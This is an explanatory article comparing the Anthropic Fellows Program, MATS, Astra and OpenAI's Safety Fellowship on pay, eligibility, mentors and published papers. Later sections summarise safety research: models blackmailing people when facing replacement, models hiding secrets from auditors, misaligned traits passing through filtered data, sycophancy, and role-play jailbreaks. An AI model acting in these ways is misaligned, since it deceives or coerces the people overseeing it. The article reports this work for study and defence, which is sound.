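# The Anthropic Fellows Program compared with MATS, Astra and other AI safety fellowships

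## What the fellowships are and how each began

An AI safety fellowship is a temporary, paid research post in which an experienced researcher supervises someone from outside the organisation, often a newcomer to the field. AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Alignment is the part of that research that tries to make systems pursue the aims their makers intend. MATS, an independent nonprofit, has run fellowships longer than the other organisations compared here. Constellation, a nonprofit research centre in Berkeley, California, runs the Astra Fellowship. Two AI companies also run fellowships. Anthropic runs the Anthropic Fellows Program, and OpenAI runs the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which it set up after an earlier round of research grants called the Superalignment Fast Grants.

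A fellow typically works full time for a few months on one question. A mentor helps to choose the question, meets the fellow regularly and criticises the work. According to Anthropic's latest call for applicants, its mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows pick one and shape it with them, aiming to produce a public output such as a paper. The fellow also gets a stipend and computing power, and belongs to a cohort.

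A fellowship differs from a job because it ends on a fixed date and the fellow need not be employed by the organisation that supplies the mentor. Like a PhD, it is an apprenticeship, but it lasts months instead of years and awards no qualification. Fellows also get more supervision than grant recipients, who are paid to carry out a plan they already have and mostly work on their own.

The number of places depends heavily on the number of mentors. A funder can pay for more stipends within weeks, but learning to tell a promising safety project from a dead end takes years, and people who can do it have their own research to do. If twenty mentors can each supervise four fellows, the programme has eighty places, no matter how many people apply or how much money it has. Anthropic's first cohort fits this pattern, with 10 to 15 fellows planned when its researchers had completed about a dozen projects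 with outside collaborators in the year before.

### MATS and Astra

MATS began in late 2021 as ML Alignment and Theory Scholars. In its early years it was known as SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. By autumn 2023 it had run cohorts of 30, 58 and 60 scholars, as it then called its fellows, and about half as many had stayed on for extensions. Its purpose is field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of researchers in a field rather than doing the research itself. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, co-executive director Ryan Kidd compared MATS to an index fund because it backs a broad range of theories about how research might make AI safer, including a few long shots. The host put the number of alumni at 446 around the start of 2026. He also said MATS was by many accounts the most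 impactful pipeline of its kind, though he is a donor to MATS, and MATS sponsors his show.

Constellation announced Astra in autumn 2023, alongside a separate programme for visiting researchers. Constellation had already helped run a machine learning bootcamp for alignment and a month-long programme on the internals of AI models with Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory. By its own count, more than 15 people from those efforts had gone on to safety work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and similar places. Constellation wanted Astra to grow and support the AI safety community, a goal very close to that of MATS, and both programmes would run that winter.

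A reader of the online announcement asked how to choose between them. Constellation's staff answered that the main differences were the advisers and the location. The programs shared only a few advisers, and Astra fellows would work in Constellation's office, where they could talk to the researchers who came in regularly.

Kidd, in a longer answer, described MATS as something like an accelerated PhD that, unlike an ordinary internship, was meant to train people to lead research. It had research strategy workshops, staff who coached the scholars, a four-month extension and a cohort of 50 to 60 spread over many research agendas. Its alumni had also started organisations together, including Apollo Research. But he thought Astra was "an obviously better choice" for some applicants. MATS had no AI governance mentors that winter, while Astra had Daniel Kokotajlo and Richard Ngo. Astra also had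 Ajeya Cotra and colleagues from the funder Open Philanthropy, who worked on large questions about how AI might develop. Only Astra was working with ARC Evals, which later became METR and tests models for dangerous abilities.

Both programs were trying to fill places, so their concessions are more credible than their advertising. Nearly all of Kidd's concessions concerned who the mentors were. Other readers also focused on the mentors, but they criticised Astra's list. They complained that it leaned towards interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), model testing, and people whose views on AI safety were similar to those of the researcher Paul Christiano. They also complained that it included nobody from agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. Constellation's staff said they might add advisers, and that some advisers had chosen not to appear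 on the website. These details are now out of date, and MATS has since added governance.

Four people were mentoring in both programmes: Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Owain Evans (who now leads the nonprofit Truthful AI), and Ethan Perez and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Anthropic staff were already training outsiders through other organisations' fellowships a year before the company announced its own.

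### The Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. That December, the company announced $10 million for outside research in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals between $100,000 and $2 million, and applicants needed no experience in alignment. Project grants ran for one to two years, according to a University of Technology Sydney funding notice. Graduate students could instead apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

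Companies train models partly by having people rate the answers, which works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Nobody can check a million lines of strange code written by a superhuman system. The team studied this problem with the models of the day by using a small model in place of the human rater. As Collin Burns explained in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), the team trained GPT-4 on the error-prone labels of a model at roughly the level of GPT-2, which got a little over 60% of answers right on a language task. GPT-4 did better than its weaker teacher. When the team added a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to make confident predictions, and so to disagree with the teacher at times, accuracy passed 80% in some cases. This was still below what GPT-4 could do with correct labels, and the method worked less well in the setting closest to real alignment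 training.

Burns argued to the audience that this kind of work needed little computing power and felt like ordinary machine learning, so newcomers could contribute at once. If he was right, money might be enough to bring them in.

The source of the money is less clear. Burns described $7 million in grants and more than $2 million in prizes, and OpenAI then moved the prize money into the grants, which accounts for most of the $10 million. OpenAI did not publish Schmidt's share. Leopold Aschenbrenner thanked Schmidt for his support in *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023) but gave no figure. An online commenter said Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic venture, contributed half or more, but cited no document, and the figure remains unconfirmed.

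OpenAI received about 2,700 applications by the February 2024 deadline and funded 50. If it spent the whole $10 million, the average award was $200,000. UVA Engineering reported that Yu Meng, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, received $200,000 for a project that included comparing training data from humans and from AI. Zhiyuan Li of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton won a joint award in April 2024 to work on the theory behind Burns's result, according to TTIC's *Research Highlight*. Both awards went to academics with their own research programmes, but two examples out of 50 are too few to show what the typical winner was like.

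Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team behind the scheme, left OpenAI in May 2024, a month after Li and Arora's award, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* quotes Leike as writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but people who spoke to Fortune (2024) confirmed that the team never received anything close to that. They added that senior staff routinely turned down the team's requests for more.

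The grants continued after the team ended. UVA Engineering announced Meng's grant in September 2024 and still listed the project in 2025. The scheme seems to have run for only one round, although OpenAI had told applicants it hoped to continue the graduate fellowship if the first year went well.

The grants could survive because they required so little work from OpenAI's researchers. Winners had to send the company a short email every quarter and share a public result at the end. Instead of a mentor, they got an invitation to a Slack workspace with other winners and OpenAI staff, and there was a plan for office hours. This was probably enough for Li and Arora, who had a question and the means to pursue it. An engineer trying to move into safety research could use $100,000 to fund a year of work, but would have no mentor to point out early on that the project will not work. Grant committees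 also judge written plans, which favours people who already know the field well enough to write a good one. Fellowships, however, depend on mentors remaining available. If fifty fellows had relied on the Superalignment team for weekly supervision, many of them would have lost their mentors that May.

OpenAI has since funded outside research in a still more hands-off way, giving $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) created. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, that the gift did not create a new programme or influence the choice of projects, but let the fund pay for more of the proposals that had already passed review. The fund totals more than £27 million, of which OpenAI supplied roughly a fifth. Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences also back it. UK AISI received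 more than 800 applications in the first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Leike, who was listed as a contributor to OpenAI's grants announcement, went to Anthropic, where he now co-leads the Alignment Science team. When Anthropic announced a fellowship in late 2024, its post opened with his endorsement of "an exceptional opportunity to join AI safety research". The call for the 2027 cohorts opens with the same line. It is not on record whether he helped design the fellowship or drew any lesson from the grants.

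Anthropic presented the program as a six-month pilot. It was aimed mainly at mid-career technical people who wanted to move into safety research, though anyone could apply. Mentor matching was to start in March 2025, and Anthropic hoped that every fellow would finish as first or joint first author of a paper. Anthropic said it started the program because the field needed more researchers and because its earlier collaborations had shown that newcomers could speed up work on its own safety priorities. The second reason marks the clearest difference in purpose from MATS, which supports a range of research agendas that its own staff may not share.

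In 2024 the charity Open Philanthropy recommended $2.4 million to FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit, for the expenses of independent researchers whom Ethan Perez, an Anthropic employee, would mentor. This looks like a forerunner of the Fellows Program, in which Anthropic provides both the money and the supervision. However, no public link between the two has surfaced, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

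The pilot grew quickly, with more than 200 fellows taking part by late 2026, and the term dropped to four months. The stated purpose also changed. In the call with a January 2026 deadline, Anthropic still said the programme was meant to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent". For the cohort that started in July, it said the aim was to foster "AI research and engineering talent", and did not mention safety in that sentence. By September there were five subject tracks, which Anthropic calls workstreams. A notice from USC Viterbi (2026), the engineering school of the University of Southern California, lists them as AI safety, security, reinforcement learning, the performance of machine learning systems, and economics and policy. Anthropic's own call for the January 2027 cohort still describes the whole programme as AI safety research, so the workstream is a better guide for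 applicants than the programme's name.

### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI announced a mentored fellowship of its own on 6 April 2026, almost two years after it dissolved the Superalignment team. The fellowship is a pilot meant to support independent safety research and "develop the next generation of talent" (OpenAI, 2026), and it runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Unlike Fast Grants recipients, fellows get a mentor from the company and a cohort, as well as a desk at Constellation if they want one. By the end they must produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. Topics range from robustness and the oversight of AI agents to ethics and privacy.

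OpenAI announced its fellowship shortly after a critical press investigation into the company, and Ronan Farrow, one of the journalists behind the investigation, drew attention to the timing. The timing is weak evidence of a motive, since a five-month programme with mentors and a partner's office takes a while to arrange. The fellowship's terms are better evidence of how much OpenAI was willing to offer. Fellows receive credits to use its models through the public API, but no access to its internal systems.

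## Choosing between the fellowships: pay, eligibility and research topics

Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open-source models and public APIs, so they have little more access to models than OpenAI's fellows do. Neither fellowship suits someone who mostly wants to study unreleased models. The two differ far more in pay, visa help and research topics.

MATS has published detailed terms for its Winter 2027 cohort, and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* gives most of Astra's terms. Anthropic's terms vary by workstream. OpenAI has announced the fewest details.

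| | Anthropic Fellows Program | MATS Winter 2027 | Astra 2026–27 | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 months from January 2027 | 12 weeks, 19 January to 10 April 2027 | 5 months, September 2026 to February 2027 | Just under 5 months, 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 |
| Stipend | $3,850 a week (about $16,700 a month) in the October postings; $4,615 a week (about $20,000 a month) for economics and policy since November | $6,400 a month | $8,400 a month | Monthly stipend; no amount in the announcement |
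| Compute budget | About $15,000 a month in technical workstreams | Up to $16,000 a month (technical) or $8,000 (non-technical) | Up to $15,000 a month in the empirical stream | API credits; no amount in the announcement |
| Housing | No | Yes, plus meals and travel | No, but shared meals at the office | None in the announcement |
| Visa help | None | J-1 | J-1, and F-1 for students | No terms in the announcement |
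| Place of work | San Francisco for most workstreams; Berkeley or London for safety and security as of June 2026; remote within the US, UK or Canada | Berkeley or London; remote in exceptional cases | Berkeley, or London for UK-based fellows; remote in rare cases | Berkeley or remote |
| Selection steps | Application, assessments, interviews, possibly references | Application, central tests, choice of streams, mentor review | Application, coding test and references, work tests, interview | Application with references; no further steps in the announcement |
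| Model access | Mainly open-source models and public APIs | No special access in the call | No special access in the call | Public API, no internal systems |
| Extension | Possible | 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month | None in the call | None in the announcement |

### What the pay is worth

The weekly stipend of $3,850 dates back at least to March 2026. WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, The Anthropic Institute (Economics & Policy)*, a job board's copy of one posting, still listed it in October. By late November Anthropic had raised the stipend for that workstream to $4,615, but it is unclear whether AI safety fellows will get the same rise. The rise would matter most to fellows outside the United States. The old British rate of £2,310 was worth about $3,100 at recent exchange rates, a fifth less than the American rate. The new British rate of £3,440 is worth almost exactly $4,615. The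 Canadian rate also went up by half.

At $3,850 a week, Anthropic pays about $16,700 a month. MATS pays three monthly stipends of $6,400 for twelve weeks of work, which comes to $1,600 a week, or about $6,900 a month. Its housing, meals and travel would have to be worth about $9,750 a month to make up the difference. Against Anthropic's higher rate, the gap would be about $13,100 a month.

Few people spend that much on living costs, even in Berkeley. If a fellow would otherwise pay $4,000 a month for a short-term rental, food and flights, MATS's package would be worth between $10,000 and $11,000 a month, which is well below Anthropic's stipend but more than Astra's $8,400. MATS is worth more than Astra if its benefits save the fellow more than about $2,000 a month. They probably do for someone moving to Berkeley, but someone who already rents there gains little from free housing and might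 do better at Astra.

The programs also differ in how long their funding lasts. Four months at Anthropic's older rate come to about $67,000, and five months at Astra come to $42,000. A MATS fellow who gets a six-month extension receives about $65,000 in cash over roughly nine months. MATS reports that more than 80% of those who apply for an extension get one. This longer period may be better for someone who needs learning time more than savings. MATS promises continued mentorship, stipend and compute during the extension but does not mention housing.

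MATS offers "$24k compute" on its application page, but its announcement says technical fellows can use up to $16,000 a month. The $24k is exactly three months at $8,000, the monthly limit for non-technical streams, so a technical fellow can expect a ceiling of about $48,000 for the twelve weeks. That monthly limit for technical fellows matches Anthropic's and Astra's, so compute is a poor reason to choose between the three.

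### Eligibility and the chance of a place

None of the four requires a doctorate, and most say they value ability more than credentials. Anthropic requires fluent Python, even for economics and policy. For Astra's empirical stream, Constellation wants strong Python and basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety. Constellation also encourages applicants to name a referee from its own network if they can, which gives people who already know the field a small advantage. OpenAI also invites applications from social scientists and specialists in privacy or human–computer interaction.

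MATS asks for two long written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test at the first stage. Applicants who reach its empirical coding test spend another three to five hours on it. MATS encourages rejected applicants to reapply and says it routinely accepts people who have applied several times.

Estimates of acceptance rates are rough. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a personal guide to the field, cites an online estimate that Anthropic accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, compared with 3–10% at other selective full-time programmes. Since 1.6% of 2,000 is 32 people, the estimate probably describes a single round, and the programme has grown since. It still suggests that people applying to Anthropic would do well to apply to other programmes too.

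Applications for the winter rounds of MATS, Astra and OpenAI have closed. MATS next opens applications on 17 December 2026, for a summer cohort that runs from 1 June to 20 August 2027. Anthropic takes applications on a rolling basis and can sometimes arrange a start outside its usual cohorts.

### Three applicants

Anthropic's higher stipend is usually irrelevant to someone who needs a visa, because the company requires fellows to have or obtain their own full-time work authorisation in the US, the UK or Canada, and to live in that country during the programme. MATS helps fellows get a J-1, a US visa for exchange visitors, and covers the cost. Constellation also supports the J-1, and it takes international students on F-1 visas who can work through their university's training schemes, if the university approves.

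A foreign student finishing a US degree may be able to get a post-study work permit without a sponsor, which could make them eligible for Anthropic's program too. An applicant who hopes to stay in the United States should check whether the J-1 would require them to spend two years at home first, as it does for some holders. Anthropic sponsors visas for many of its permanent staff, so a foreign researcher could do MATS or Astra first and apply for a job at Anthropic afterwards.

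Governance and theory applicants have fewer options at Anthropic, because most places are for empirical work on models. The economics and policy workstream is the exception. Its possible projects include measuring AI's effect on labour markets, studying whether AI helps cyber attackers more than defenders, and finding early signs that AI systems are improving themselves. But Anthropic wants empirical researchers for this workstream too, and wants them to take direction rather than pursue their own agenda.

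MATS is the only one of the four fellowships with a theory track, and it also has separate tracks for strategy and forecasting and for policy and governance. It particularly welcomes policy professionals with experience in areas such as national security or US–China relations. Astra suits people who want to choose their own research question. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, most fellows work on a mentor's priorities, but a small number do independent research on subjects such as how to prevent extreme concentrations of power. That stream has no general coding test and includes a $2,000 travel budget.

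Philosophers, lawyers and economists may also consider Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, a separate four-month post that pays between $100,000 and $167,000, or at least $25,000 a month. Fellows must already be able to work in the United States. They get access to frontier Claude models and internal evaluation tools, and they mostly test and improve how well Claude reasons in their own discipline. A legal scholar who wants to write about how governments should regulate AI would be better off at MATS or Astra, even though they pay less.

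The Anthropic Fellows Program is the best first choice for an applicant who wants a job at Anthropic. A mentor learns much more about a fellow from four months of joint work than from an interview, and more than a third of past fellows have gone on to work at the company, though it doesn't guarantee offers. MATS is a sensible second application, since some of its mentors work at Anthropic. In 2025, an Anthropic researcher who was encouraging people to apply said the two programmes together were probably the company's main source of recruits for safety roles.

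The Anthropic Residency is an alternative for professors, technical founders and very experienced engineers. It lasts six weeks to six months and pays at a rate equivalent to $350,000–$500,000 a year. Its latest round closed on 22 November.

### The dispute over two papers

That 2025 recommendation appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, and started an argument. One reader replied that two of the roughly six papers from the latest round were not about safety, and advised applicants to make sure they would not end up on such a project.

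One of the two, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, showed that reasoning models sometimes do worse when they reason for longer. In one test, longer reasoning affected how models responded to questions about their own survival, but the critic thought this was too small a part of the paper to make it a safety paper.

The critic objected more strongly to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which describes a way to train a model without correct answers from people. The method looks for a set of answers that predict one another well. The critic considered this capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more capable, because the abstract said the method could improve the training of frontier models. The paper reported gains in truthfulness and in being helpful and harmless. But the critic pointed out that the truthfulness test mostly checks whether a model avoids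 common misconceptions, and that the other test consists almost entirely of innocent requests, such as one for a sudoku puzzle, so a model could do better on both without becoming any safer.

The elicitation paper can be defended on the grounds that it deals with much the same problem as the Superalignment team's experiments with weak teachers, and research on that problem will often make models more capable as well. The critic replied that a method that rewards consistency cannot distinguish good values from bad ones, because a harmful set of goals can be perfectly consistent. This serious objection shows that the method would not align a model by itself, although it might still be useful alongside something that supplied the right values.

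One defender of the programme accepted, for the sake of argument, that about one project in six was not mainly about safety and another was useful for both safety and capabilities. He thought this a good ratio. He argued that research often changes direction, and that the inverse scaling work had grown out of a safety project several years old. He also thought that fellows who found something interesting but unrelated to safety should not have to leave with nothing to publish. He estimated that the world invests about thirty times as much in capabilities as in safety, so a little more capabilities work would make hardly any difference.

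The critic replied that people applying to a safety programme should know this in advance, and asked whether it was "safetywashing". The word is modelled on greenwashing, and much of the argument that followed was about what it meant. One side took it to imply bad faith. A defender who knew some of the researchers was confident that they cared about safety, and thought that if the papers were a mistake, an honest mistake was the simpler explanation. The other side answered that intent didn't matter, because a company with billions of dollars at stake can bias its researchers' judgement in its favour without anyone noticing. They argued that outsiders would be suspicious of "cigarette safety" research at a tobacco company for the same reason.

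Neither side could prove much about motives from the papers, and an applicant does not need to settle the matter. But the defender who vouched for the researchers also said, when discussing the supervisors, that he would not necessarily expect junior people who wanted a job to stand up to a senior mentor. Fellows are in that position, so it is better to object to a project before accepting it.

### Anthropic's wider programme

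In March 2026 Anthropic was still advertising for an "AI Safety Fellow" and wanted people "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". By June it had added the three workstreams outside safety and security, and it used a broader criterion, asking for people who wanted AI to be "safe and beneficial for society as a whole".

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, usually on large sets of tasks that a computer can score. Fellows in that workstream may build such tasks to make Claude better at something they know well, and may also build tasks related to safety. Applicants therefore cannot tell from the workstream's name what kind of research they would do. Projects in machine learning systems include simulating how AI chips process workloads and building infrastructure for other fellows.

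Anthropic describes some of these projects as capabilities-focused, and it supports the fellows working on them. Constellation supports fellows working on safety and security and runs their Berkeley workspace. In June, everyone applied through Constellation. Anthropic asked candidates for their preferences but considered them for every workstream by default, and it planned to separate the applications later. WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning* shows that by October those two workstreams had their own posting, with direct applications to Anthropic and a workspace in San Francisco.

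This addresses part of the 2025 complaint, because applicants can now see that some fellowships involve making Claude more capable. It doesn't prevent projects in the safety workstream from moving away from safety research. Both disputed papers came out of the programme when it was only for safety research.

### What to ask before accepting a project

An applicant to Anthropic should first ask which workstream the offer is for and whether Constellation or Anthropic will support the project, since the answers will show how the company classifies the work. It also helps to get the stipend in writing, because rates may now differ between workstreams.

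Applicants can ask the mentor what the project would show about safety if it worked, and which measurement would show it. If the only planned tests are of general ability, the fellow may spend four months on a paper like the elicitation one. Applicants can also ask what happens if the most interesting result has nothing to do with safety, who decides whether to publish it, and whether a fellow can turn down or change projects without losing their place. A choice of projects doesn't help someone who came to do safety research much if every project is about capabilities.

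The same questions about the research apply at MATS and Astra, since a mentor at a nonprofit can also propose work that mainly improves models. MATS fellows should check which compute limit covers their stream and whether housing continues during an extension. Applicants to OpenAI's fellowship need to know its stipend, visa terms and API budget before they can compare it with the others.

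## Shared mentors, offices and papers

The programmes offer different terms, but many of the same people work in them, often in the same building. For example, Joe Benton of Anthropic, who works on ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, is on the mentor lists of the Anthropic Fellows Program, MATS and Astra.

### Constellation's role

Constellation is involved in three of the four programmes. It runs Astra and the Berkeley workspace for Anthropic's safety fellows, and Anthropic says Constellation also managed those fellows' applications and interviews in spring 2026. OpenAI's fellows can have desks in the Berkeley workspace too, and OpenAI directs questions about applications to a Constellation email address, which suggests that Constellation does at least some of OpenAI's admissions work.

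Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*, a funding directory, lists the same start and end dates for Astra as OpenAI gives for its own fellowship, and both programmes closed applications on 3 May. The match is probably deliberate, since it lets Constellation receive the two groups together.

An OpenAI fellow who takes a desk in Berkeley will work alongside Astra fellows at Constellation, a research centre with more than 300 visitors a week. Constellation also hosts full-time safety researchers for three to six months at a time and houses new organisations. For someone who will be in Berkeley anyway, the chance to meet other researchers is a poor reason to choose one of these programmes over another. Sharing a centre also means that three programmes would suffer at once if Constellation ran short of space or money.

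### Which mentors work in more than one programme

In March 2026 Anthropic named 15 potential mentors for its safety fellows. MATS's *Anthropic* stream has 11 mentors for autumn 2026, and nine people are on both lists: Joe Benton, Sam Bowman, Trenton Bricken, Nicholas Carlini, Kyle Fish, Samuel Marks, Ethan Perez, Sara Price and Fabien Roger. Six people, including Jan Leike and Collin Burns, were only on Anthropic's March list. Only MATS listed Stephen McAleer and Jack Lindsey. By May, Anthropic's list had 12 names and no longer included Carlini, so the overlap was eight.

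These counts probably understate the overlap, because Anthropic presented its 15 names as examples. Lindsey, who was not listed, has written a paper with an Anthropic fellow. But a potential mentor may take nobody in a given round. Still, about two in three of the safety mentors Anthropic named also offer projects through MATS.

Sharing mentors matters most to people who cannot get into the Anthropic Fellows Program for reasons unrelated to research. A foreign researcher who needs a J-1 visa can work with Marks or Perez through MATS. Someone who needs no visa can apply to both programmes and have two chances to work with the same mentor.

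MATS called the stream the *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* in the previous cohort. It had the same 11 mentors plus Scott Emmons and Milad Nasr, and MATS now lists Anthropic as the employer of all 13. The old name may reflect that McAleer and Nasr had previously worked at OpenAI and that OpenAI researchers also came to pitch projects. The stream may no longer be a route to OpenAI.

Astra shares fewer mentors with the other programmes. Constellation's Astra Fellowship lists 11 mentors for empirical research, five of them from Redwood Research. One of the five, Aryan Bhatt, was an Astra fellow under Buck Shlegeris and now runs a team at Redwood. The list also includes Benton, and Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, but according to a note, these three take part through their own employers' fellowships, which Constellation helps to run. Astra applicants who want to work with Benton may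 therefore need to ask first which programme the place would be in.

Owain Evans and Jan Betley of Truthful AI both mentor Astra fellows. Evans has also supervised research by Anthropic fellows and MATS fellows, although he works for neither Anthropic nor MATS. The Anthropic Fellows Program accepts some mentors from outside the company.

If nine people at one company choose many of the projects in two programmes, researchers in the field have fewer places to pursue an idea that all nine find unpromising. This affects MATS less than Anthropic because MATS has many other streams.

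### How a fellow gets a project

Applicants to MATS's Anthropic stream submit one application, which all the mentors consider. The programme begins with a pitch session run by Anthropic, where mentors describe projects they want someone to take on. Fellows can also pitch their own ideas. They then have about a week to try out the projects that interest them, for instance by running a quick experiment to see whether an idea is workable, before they submit their preferences. Assignments start in the second week. Whoever pitched the project becomes the main mentor, and others can join as co-mentors.

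When the megastream was running, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and other organisations pitched at this session, and MATS gave Shlegeris as an example of a possible main mentor. The current description mentions only Anthropic. An applicant who wants a Redwood mentor is now probably better off at Astra.

Anthropic's fellows also choose from their mentors' pitches, though the company gives less detail about the timetable. Constellation reverses the order at Astra, pairing fellows with mentors before the mentors' organisations pitch projects to them.

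Applicants with a strong view about which question to study will probably prefer to see the projects first, while those newer to the field may care more about who will teach them, which Astra settles earlier. The trial week at MATS also lets fellows discover that a project is weak while it is still easy to drop. But the autumn 2026 programme lasted ten weeks, two fewer than the winter one will, and the nine weeks left after the trial are a short time to produce a paper. MATS says that fellows in the Anthropic stream often get funding and mentorship afterwards to finish their project, and that this usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. By the time the paper comes out, the fellow may have moved to another employer or fellowship.

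### Working out where a paper came from

The acknowledgements and author contribution statement, usually near the end of a paper, tend to be the most useful places to find the programme behind it. Footnotes to the authors' names sometimes show that an author did the work during a fellowship. The affiliations under the title may show only where an author works now.

Some fellowship papers are easy to attribute because they involve a single programme. In its acknowledgements, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) credits MATS with support and computing power and mentions no other programme. According to the contributions statement, one author conceived the project, ran every experiment and led the writing, while another supervised.

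Subliminal learning, the best-known result from the Anthropic Fellows Program, is less straightforward. The fellows were Alex Cloud and Minh Le, supervised by Marks of Anthropic and Evans of Truthful AI. As Anthropic describes the experiment, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generates number sequences unrelated to owls, and a "student" model trained on those sequences acquires the same preference. Misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way, even when the data is rigorously filtered.

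The effect occurs only when the teacher and student share a base model, the model each started from before its special training. If the numbers contained a coded message about owls, a capable student with a different base model might also be able to learn from it. Since only students with the teacher's base model pick up the trait, it is probably transmitted through statistical patterns that have this effect only on those models. A company that trains a new model on the output of an older one with the same base therefore cannot rely on checking the text for harmful content.

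Marks and Evans also supervised a project that came out in December 2025, but its lead researcher was a MATS fellow. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer plain-English questions about activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something can run it on a prompt, copy some of its activations into a prompt for a second model, the oracle, and ask what the first model is trying to do.

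The insertion works by addition. Where the oracle's prompt has a placeholder, the oracle has an activation h of its own, and the method replaces it with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the activation from the suspect model and ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the same length as h before adding it, so activations from different sources all arrive at a suitable size.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's hidden instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after a passage. Training the smallest oracle with a reported cost took ten hours on one H100 chip, which any of these fellowships could easily afford.

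They then tested the oracles on models with secrets. In one test, 20 models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside a model. In another test, where the secret was an encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. It matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind on three of four such tasks.

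These are good results for a method that needs so little adjustment between tasks, but 21% is still a low score. The oracles are often wrong, and they don't signal when an answer is uncertain because nobody trained them to. The test models were also simpler than real products. AuditBench, another project with MATS fellows and Marks among its authors, gives a further reason for caution. Its team built 56 models with hidden behaviours and found that auditing tools that did well in isolation often failed to help an AI agent conduct a whole audit.

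*Activation Oracles* involved several organisations. Adam Karvonen lists both MATS and Truthful AI as affiliations, and according to the acknowledgements he did the work as a MATS fellow. He led the project, built the training code, ran most of the experiments and wrote the first draft. James Chua of Truthful AI trained the misaligned models for one of the tests, and researchers at two European universities helped with that test. Three Anthropic employees ran all the experiments involving Claude Haiku 3.5. A MATS fellow could not have run these alone, because they required the model's activations and Anthropic does not release its weights. Karvonen and his colleagues also thank Constellation for hosting them.

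No author lists the Anthropic Fellows Program as an affiliation. Marks and Evans had supervised the work on subliminal learning, but this paper did not come from the same program.

### A paper from two programmes

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied the helpful character that chatbots normally play. Christina Lu lists MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program and the University of Oxford as her affiliations. Jonathan Michala lists MATS, and the other three authors, including Lindsey and Fish, work at Anthropic. The paper used a method similar to that of persona vectors, an earlier project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which showed that traits in a model's character can correspond to directions in its activations. Researchers can measure how far a model has moved in one of these directions and push it back.

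The team asked three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the normal assistant. The team could then track this resemblance during a conversation. Coding and writing tasks kept the models close to their usual character. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, made them drift from it, and models that had drifted were more likely to answer harmful requests.

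As a remedy, Lu and colleagues tried raising a model's activations back to a chosen point on the scale whenever they fell below it. In two of the models, this cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks (prompts that use a character to get round safety training) by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The team chose the settings partly by their scores on these same tests, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new ones.

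The affiliations show that the paper came out of two programmes. They don't show whether Lu held the fellowships one after the other, or how much of the work she did in each.

A paper's affiliations and acknowledgements are a more reliable guide to who did the work than a company's list of projects. Anthropic includes "Agentic Misalignment" among its fellows' projects. The study put 16 leading models in simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers did harmful things, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. Anthropic's summary credits "fellows" without naming any. This is good evidence that fellows took part, but it doesn't show who led the work, how much Anthropic's employees did, or whether another programme also supported one of the authors.

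### Why the programmes' totals do not add up

MATS keeps a public list of papers and names the MATS fellows on each. Their share of the authorship varies. A well-known 2023 paper on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, has 19 authors, including one MATS fellow, Meg Tong. Perez and Bowman were among her co-authors. The 2025 paper on emergent misalignment, which found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in general, has eight authors, including one MATS fellow, Daniel Tan. Evans is the last author, and another author, Martín Soto, has been an Astra fellow. AuditBench has two MATS fellows among its 11 authors, and neither is the first author.

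MATS can fairly list all of these papers, since its fellows worked on them. But a total that includes them counts every paper MATS fellows contributed to, not just the ones they led.

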